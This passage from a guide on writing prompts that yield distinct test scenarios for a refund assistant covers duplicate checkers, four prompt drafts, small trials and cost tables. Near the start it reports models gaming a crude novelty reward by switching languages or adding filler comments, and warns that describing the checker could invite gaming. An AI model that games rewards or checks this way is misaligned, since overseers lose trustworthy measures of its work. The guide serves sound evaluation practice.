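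Li and colleagues saw what strong pressure on a crude detector can do. In one experiment, they replaced their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. These are the average numbers of distinct answers out of ten on *NOVELTYBENCH* for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training reward | Distinct answers |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 2.08 |
| Quality × unique four-word sequences | 3.59 |
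| Quality × classifier's verdict | 5.49 |

Counting word sequences recovered some variety, but less than half of what quality-only training had removed. In maths training, a model often raised its count by writing in another language or by adding comments on how hard the problem was. Average accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5% with word-sequence counting, 23.4% with quality-only training and 26.9% with the classifier.

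Even the classifier's success calls for some caution, because the training reward and the *NOVELTYBENCH* score both rest on the same collection of human labels. A model could therefore have learned the classifier's quirks as well as real variety. The two Bellroy answers look like a mild case of this. But separate judges also preferred the answers from this training, which would be surprising if the model had learned only those quirks.

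A single request puts much less pressure on the checker than training does, but repeated attempts add to it. Suppose the team asks for a replacement whenever the checker finds a duplicate, and keeps the first one that passes. If 80% of the model's attempts are duplicates (the invented rate for routine approvals used earlier) and the checker has the error rates from the maths test, the share of accepted replacements that are duplicates is

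$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.26}{0.80 \times 0.26 + 0.20 \times 0.82} \approx 0.56.$$

Even if the model wrote the same way as before, more than half of the accepted scenarios would be repeats that the checker missed. Telling the model exactly why each attempt failed could make this worse if the reason describes how the checker works, such as "similarity above 0.8". A reason that describes what happens in the shop is more useful, such as "This is another refusal because the deadline has passed."

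The team should share the definition but keep the detection method out of the generating prompt. The checker should work from the finished scenarios, not from the generating model's labels.

### Saying who does what

The instruction should name the checker, give it a rule and specify what happens to an item that fails. Dropping the item is best when a program will run every test and report a percentage, because duplicates distort that percentage. Replacing it makes sense only when dropping it leaves a gap. The request should name that gap, since asking only for the missing number of items encourages padding. The checker must then compare the replacement with the whole list, not just with the item it replaced. Flagging suits doubtful pairs, such as requests on days 30 and 31, which look alike but test opposite decisions.

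For the refund tests, the team could tell the generating model:

"Two scenarios are duplicates if the shop makes the same decision for the same reason in both. A separate reviewer will compare the finished scenarios and remove duplicates. A shorter list is acceptable, so do not add scenarios just to reach a number."

A different model, or the same one in a new conversation, would then receive the scenarios and the shop's rules, without the writer's explanations:

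"First list any scenario that has no order history or no opening message, or in which the customer is not asking this shop for a refund. For every other scenario, give the shop's decision and quote the fact that leads to it. Then list each pair of scenarios that get the same decision for the same reason. Differences in names, products, prices or wording do not count. Mark a pair 'unsure' if the shop's rules do not settle it. Do not delete, rewrite or add any scenario."

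Nobody has tested these two prompts. They leave the final decision to a named tester, who reads the suspected pairs, keeps the better scenario from each pair that really is a duplicate, and discards unusable scenarios. With only ten scenarios, the tester should also read the rest, because the model may have missed a duplicate. With a thousand, the tester can estimate how many duplicates remain by checking a random sample of the pairs that weren't flagged, although rare kinds of scenario may need a separate sample.

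An "unsure" verdict can also reveal a gap in the shop's policy. If the policy doesn't specify whether a replacement item gets a new 30-day period, no checker can decide whether two scenarios about replacements are duplicates, and the assistant under test can't decide what to tell the customer.

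## Assembling a clause and testing it before use

The refund team now has a definition of difference, a list of categories, a rule for short lists and a reviewer. Parts that work well alone can contradict each other when combined into one instruction, so it's easiest to start with the plainest request and add one part at a time.

### Four drafts

Nobody has tested these drafts on a model. Draft 1 is the request the team started with:

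> Give ten different test scenarios for an assistant that handles refund requests.

Draft 2 adds the definition and the categories:

> Write ten test scenarios for an assistant that handles refund requests. Two scenarios are different only if the shop must make a different decision, or the same decision for a different reason. Include at least one scenario under each heading:
> - Refund due: unused, delivered within the last 30 days, order number given.
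> - Too late: delivered more than 30 days ago.
> - No proof: no order number, and no matching order in the shop's records.
> - Already paid: the shop has already refunded this item.
> - Different card: the customer wants the money on a card they did not pay with.
>
> Use the heading "Other" for any other problem. Give each scenario one heading and no second problem.

The definition rules out renamed copies, and the model can use the headings to find real differences. The category list in an earlier section set a quota of two scenarios under most headings. That quota conflicts with this definition because two ordinary late requests get the same refusal for the same reason, which makes them duplicates. The quota therefore becomes "at least one".

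Draft 3 replaces the fixed number and sets a minimum content for each scenario. New wording is in italics:

> Write *at least five and at most ten* test scenarios for an assistant that handles refund requests. Two scenarios are different only if the shop must make a different decision, or the same decision for a different reason. Include at least one scenario under each heading:
> - Refund due: unused, delivered within the last 30 days, order number given.
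> - Too late: delivered more than 30 days ago.
> - No proof: no order number, and no matching order in the shop's records.
> - Already paid: the shop has refunded this same item.
> - Different card: the customer wants the money on a card they did not pay with.
>
> Use the heading "Other" for any other problem. Give each scenario one heading and no second problem. *In every scenario, the customer asks this shop for a refund. Show the order history and the customer's opening message.*
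>
> *Continue as long as you can find another scenario that meets these rules. If you stop before ten, name two scenarios you rejected, from different headings, and say which listed scenario each one repeats.*

The team knows that five distinct scenarios exist, so the minimum shouldn't cause padding. But Barali and Paudel tested only lists of single strings, and a refund scenario has several parts that a model could invent.

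Draft 4 adds exclusions and a check:

> Write at least five and at most ten test scenarios for an assistant that handles refund requests. Two scenarios are different only if the shop must make a different decision, or the same decision for a different reason. Include at least one scenario under each heading:
> - Refund due: unused, delivered within the last 30 days, order number given.
> - Too late: delivered more than 30 days ago.
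> - No proof: no order number, and no matching order in the shop's records.
> - Already paid: the shop has refunded this same item.
> - Different card: the customer wants the money on a card they did not pay with.
>
> Use the heading "Other" for any other problem. Give each scenario one heading and no second problem. In every scenario, the customer asks this shop for a refund. Show the order history and the customer's opening message.
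>
> *Leave out two cases that we already test: a gift returned by the person who received it, and a parcel that never arrived. Before each scenario, write one line with the shop's decision and the fact that leads to it.*
>
> Continue as long as you can find another scenario that meets these rules. If you stop before ten, name two scenarios you rejected, from different headings, and say which listed scenario each one repeats. *A separate reviewer will work out each decision from the scenario alone and remove duplicates.*

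Both exclusions fall outside the five headings, so the model can still fill every heading.

The reviewer gets the scenarios without the decision lines, along with the review prompt from the section on checkers and one more sentence: "List any scenario whose facts do not fit its heading."

Wording copied from several sources can also conflict. In their exclusion prompt, for example, Chen and colleagues tell the model not to mention its earlier responses. That instruction would contradict a request to contrast each item with an earlier one.

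### The laziest reply

The team can look for loopholes before it runs anything:

1. Write the reply that takes the least effort and breaks none of the rules.
2. Mark every scenario the team would throw away.
3. Find the phrase that let each one through.
4. Repair that phrase and nothing else.
5. Write a good scenario and make sure the repaired clause still allows it.
6. Repeat until the team would keep most of the laziest reply, or until deleting the bad scenarios takes less work than another repair.

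The laziest reply to draft 1 is ten routine approvals with different names. The phrase to repair is "ten different", and the definition in draft 2 repairs it. The laziest reply to draft 2 has one scenario under each heading and five under "Other", where customers ask about delivery times or how to clean a kettle. Two phrases allow those five. "Ten" requires more scenarios than the headings supply, and "for an assistant that handles refund requests" doesn't require anyone to request a refund. Draft 3 repairs both phrases.

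With draft 3, a model can put a scenario under the wrong heading or claim a difference that isn't there, because nobody is assigned to check. Draft 4 assigns the check but still allows a lazy reply, with five scenarios in which the customer states the deciding fact, such as "This arrived 45 days ago. Can I have my money back?" These scenarios are distinct and valid, but they are very easy tests. The draft allows them because "Show the order history and the customer's opening message" doesn't specify where the deciding fact appears. The team could add "In at least two scenarios, only the order history reveals the deciding fact."

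Step 5 guards against repairs that exclude too much. For example, "no second problem" would wrongly exclude customers who are late and also have no proof of purchase if the team wanted them in this batch.

### One faulty reply under all four drafts

The following reply is invented, and the table shortens each scenario to its main facts.

| | Heading | Facts | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund due | Maria's sweater arrived 5 days ago. It is unused, and she gives her order number. | – |
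| 2 | Refund due | James's kettle arrived 6 days ago. It is unused, and he gives his order number. | Renamed duplicate of 1 |
| 3 | Too late | Tom's headphones arrived 45 days ago. | – |
| 4 | No proof | Aisha has no order number, and the shop can't find her order. | – |
| 5 | Already paid | The shop refunded Leon's backpack on Monday, and he asks again. | – |
| 6 | Already paid | The shop refunded Omar's toaster in May. He now wants a refund for an unused lamp that arrived 8 days ago, and gives its order number. | Mislabelled, because the shop owes this refund |
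| 7 | Different card | Priya wants the money on her new card. | – |
| 8 | Other | Dana asks how to remove limescale from her kettle. | Irrelevant |
| 9 | Other | Lena returned one chair from a pair and wants the price of both. | – |
| 10 | Too late | Ravi's blender arrived 60 days ago. The model adds: "Unlike Tom, Ravi is entitled to a refund." | False contrast with 3 |

Only six of the ten scenarios are distinct and usable. The next table shows how each draft treats the four faults.

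| Fault | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed duplicate | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden and checked |
| Mislabelled category | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden and checked |
| Irrelevant item | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden and checked |
| False contrast | Allowed | Duplicate forbidden, claim unchecked | Duplicate forbidden, claim unchecked | Forbidden and checked |

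A model may still write something the clause forbids, especially under draft 2, where the fixed number encourages padding.

Dana's question passes draft 2 because no other scenario calls for the same response. Ravi's blender is a duplicate under draft 2, but a tester who trusts the model's note would keep it. Under draft 4, the model has to state the decision and the deciding fact, and "60 days ago" makes the claim hard to defend. The reviewer then sees only the scenario. The reviewer can also make mistakes, so the check may miss a duplicate.

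### Choosing the parts for another task

A team with a different task may need only some of these parts. The costs below are rough figures for ten short scenarios.

| Approach | Cost | What it controls | Cheapest evasion | Best companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "different" | Almost nothing | Exact copies | New names and products | A definition of difference |
| Definition of difference | About 30 tokens | What counts as a duplicate | Trivial versions of one reason | Category coverage |
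| Axes of variation | A table of values | How far apart items are | Varying everything except the decision | Required values |
| Category coverage | About 100 tokens | Which kinds must appear | The wrong item under a heading | A defining fact for each heading |
| Shortfall permission | About 50 tokens | Padding | Stopping at the minimum | Named rejected items |
| List prompting | One call | Repeats within a reply | Thin items near the end | Minimum content for every item |
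| Independent sampling | Ten calls | Space and attention for each item | The same typical item ten times | A different plan for each call |
| Iterative prompting | Ten calls and much rereading | Repeats of anything shown so far | Drifting off the task | The full task in every request |
| Exclusion list | About 30 tokens per entry | Repeats of earlier replies | A close neighbour of a listed item | Entries that record the idea |
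| Contrast statements | About 25 tokens each | Whether a reader has a claim to check | A true but irrelevant difference | A limit on which differences count |
| Separate checker | About 2,000 tokens | Faults in finished items | An error the checker also makes | A person who reads flagged pairs |

Iterative prompting can be worth the extra turns when answers are short. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), ten models produced an average of 2.9 distinct valid names by default on prompts about professions, and 8.2 when the user kept asking for alternatives.

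### A small trial

The team can run a trial to find out whether a longer draft earns its extra cost. To compare drafts 2 and 4:

1. Before the first run, fix the model, its settings, the equivalence rule and the meaning of "acceptable". Here, the equivalence rule is the definition in draft 2, and a scenario is acceptable if it contains a refund request and enough facts to decide it.
2. Send each draft equally often, always in a new conversation. Alternate between the drafts so that a change to the model affects both.
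3. Give each reply a random code, and remove the headings, decision lines and rejected scenarios, which would reveal the draft.
4. Have someone who can't see which draft produced which reply group the scenarios and count the groups with at least one acceptable member. Repeats add nothing, as in *NOVELTYBENCH*.
5. Divide that count by the number of calls and by the number of tokens in thousands, including the reviewer's.

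The length of a list may still reveal which draft was used, but this is much better than scoring with the drafts in view. A person should do the scoring if possible. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment with ten simultaneous instructions in which a judge model rated 65.7% of answers fully compliant, while a program rated only 21.3% fully compliant.

These averages are invented. The middle column combines two lists from draft 2, which together cost about as much as one list from draft 4 with its review.

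| | Draft 2 | Draft 2, two lists combined | Draft 4 with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios returned | 10 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Distinct acceptable scenarios | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Calls | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tokens | 1,650 | 3,300 | 3,500 |
| Distinct acceptable per call | 5.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Distinct acceptable per 1,000 tokens | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Scenarios to discard | 4.2 | 13.4 | 0.5 |

Drafts 2 and 4 produce almost the same number of useful scenarios at equal cost. Draft 2 looks far more efficient in the first column, but its rate falls with a second list, which mostly repeats the first. The main advantage of draft 4 in this example is that the tester has much less to throw away.

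### How many runs are enough

One run of each draft shows very little, because the same draft can yield five useful scenarios one time and eight the next. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the count between runs of one draft, and $\delta$ the smallest difference the team cares about. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each draft needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 s^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

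runs. If $s = 1.2$, that means 6 runs per draft for a difference of two scenarios, 23 for a difference of one, and 91 for half a scenario. The formula runs slightly low for small samples, so 6 should be 7 or 8. About ten pilot runs will give a rough value for $s$.

The same formula gives the figure in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), nine runs per system to detect a gain of 2 percentage points when the standard deviation is 1.5 points. Five runs are rarely enough. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) simulated comparisons with one model, one prompt and five runs per condition, and these detected even a large effect only 15% to 23% of the time. For the refund team, 25 runs of each draft would be a sensible default. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures how stable models' reasoning is, uses 30 per configuration.

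By this formula, confirming the difference between 6.6 and 7.0 in the invented table would take about 140 runs per column. That isn't worth doing, because the number of discarded scenarios is a better basis for choosing between the drafts.

More runs also can't show whether the result holds for other tasks. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. They calculated that, for the median model, unlimited repetition could narrow the uncertainty about new problems by at most 14%. A team that wants a general template should therefore try both drafts on several kinds of request, such as delivery complaints and lost passwords.

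### When a short clause is better

A model can follow an added rule and still give a worse answer because of it. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 40 requests for explanations, advice, comparisons or technical detail. They sent each request unchanged and again with one of eight small restrictions, such as "Do not use any commas in your response." A judge model then compared the two answers side by side and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic.

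With GPT-4o as the judge, the restricted answers scored 17% lower for Mistral 7B, 31% lower for GPT-4o mini and 48% lower for Qwen 2.5 7B. (Another judge put Mistral's loss at 14%.) Llama's larger 70-billion-parameter model lost more than its 8-billion-parameter one. Ten people also compared 960 pairs without being told which answer was restricted, and their ratings of thoroughness fell by 17% to 47% across three models. The missing commas may have let them guess which answer was restricted, but a separate count of facts in a sample of 192 pairs also found that the restricted answers kept only about half of the original claims.

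The models could usually write a fuller answer within the restriction. When they answered freely first and then rewrote the answer to fit, Llama 3.1 8B's answers kept 96% of their normal length, up from 49%, and Mistral's kept 91%, up from 52%. Qwen's reached only 59%, up from 13%.

These results don't apply directly to distinctness clauses. Banning commas has nothing to do with the content of an answer, whereas a definition of difference tells the model what content to produce. The models were also mostly small, and none was writing a list. But four more realistic restrictions caused similar losses in two of the models. Telling Qwen to skip its usual opening, such as "Certainly!", made its answers 40% less thorough. So the team should remove instructions about tone, punctuation and opening phrases before it cuts anything from its definition.

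Long clauses also give the model more chances to miss something. Draft 4 contains roughly fifteen requirements. If a model met each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all fifteen only 46% of the time. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found the same pattern in practice. Models followed most individual instructions but satisfied all of them less often as the number rose. In Eliav's tests in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), none of five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, gave a single fully compliant answer once there were 80 rules.

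Where a requirement applies in the reply also affects whether the model follows it. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, added other tasks to prompts that already contained a formatting rule. Models were most likely to forget rules about the end of a reply, with compliance falling by up to 50 percentage points, but they still followed bans on particular words well. In draft 4, the model is therefore most likely to forget the rejected scenarios. Stating the rule prominently at the top of the prompt and adding a reminder at the end brought overall compliance to at least 90%, so the team could end the prompt with "Remember to name the rejected scenarios."

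A demanding output format can also reduce accuracy, at least for some models. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 89% of a set of hard maths problems in ordinary prose but 53% when it had to fill in a detailed JSON form as it worked, largely because it ran out of space. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found no such loss for the same model on other problems, though open-weight models often did worse. In both studies, the affected models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they answered first and formatted afterwards. If the refund team needs its scenarios in a table, it can ask for the table in a second call.

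The trial described above could miss a loss of quality, because it counts both thin and rich scenarios as acceptable. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured a drop of only 3.5% when a judge rated Llama's answers one at a time, but 23% when it saw the same kinds of answers in pairs. The team should therefore also show a tester scenarios on the same problem from each draft, side by side and without saying which draft each came from, and ask which would make the better test.

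A short clause is usually enough when only one thing can sensibly vary, as with a list of countries, or when someone will read every item and can delete the bad ones. It is also safer for a small model that struggles with long instructions. For a single batch of ten refund scenarios, it would probably be enough to change "ten" to "up to ten" in draft 2 and spend a few minutes deleting bad items. Draft 4 makes more sense when the team generates new tests every week and runs them without reading each one.
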